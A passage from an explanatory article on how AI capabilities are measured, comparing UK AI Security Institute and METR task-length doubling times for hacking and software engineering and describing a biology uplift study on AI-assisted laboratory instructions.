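If evaluators agree only on which capability to track, though, their results may not be comparable. A common unit would help. The UK institute and METR use different tasks, but both measure task length in human working time, so readers can compare their estimates directly. The UK institute's doubling time for hacking is 4.7 months, close to METR's figure for software engineering, which Help Net Security gives as about 4.2 months for the same period since late 2024. The two estimates aren't independent, because the UK institute adopted METR's method and both organisations test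 many of the same models.

Working time isn't a suitable measure of every capability. To measure how much AI helps people with biology, the UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for people using AI as for a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Researchers could report the same ratio for newer models and different laboratory tasks, but they would need to watch for changes in the comparison group, because people who search the internet now often get answers written by AI.
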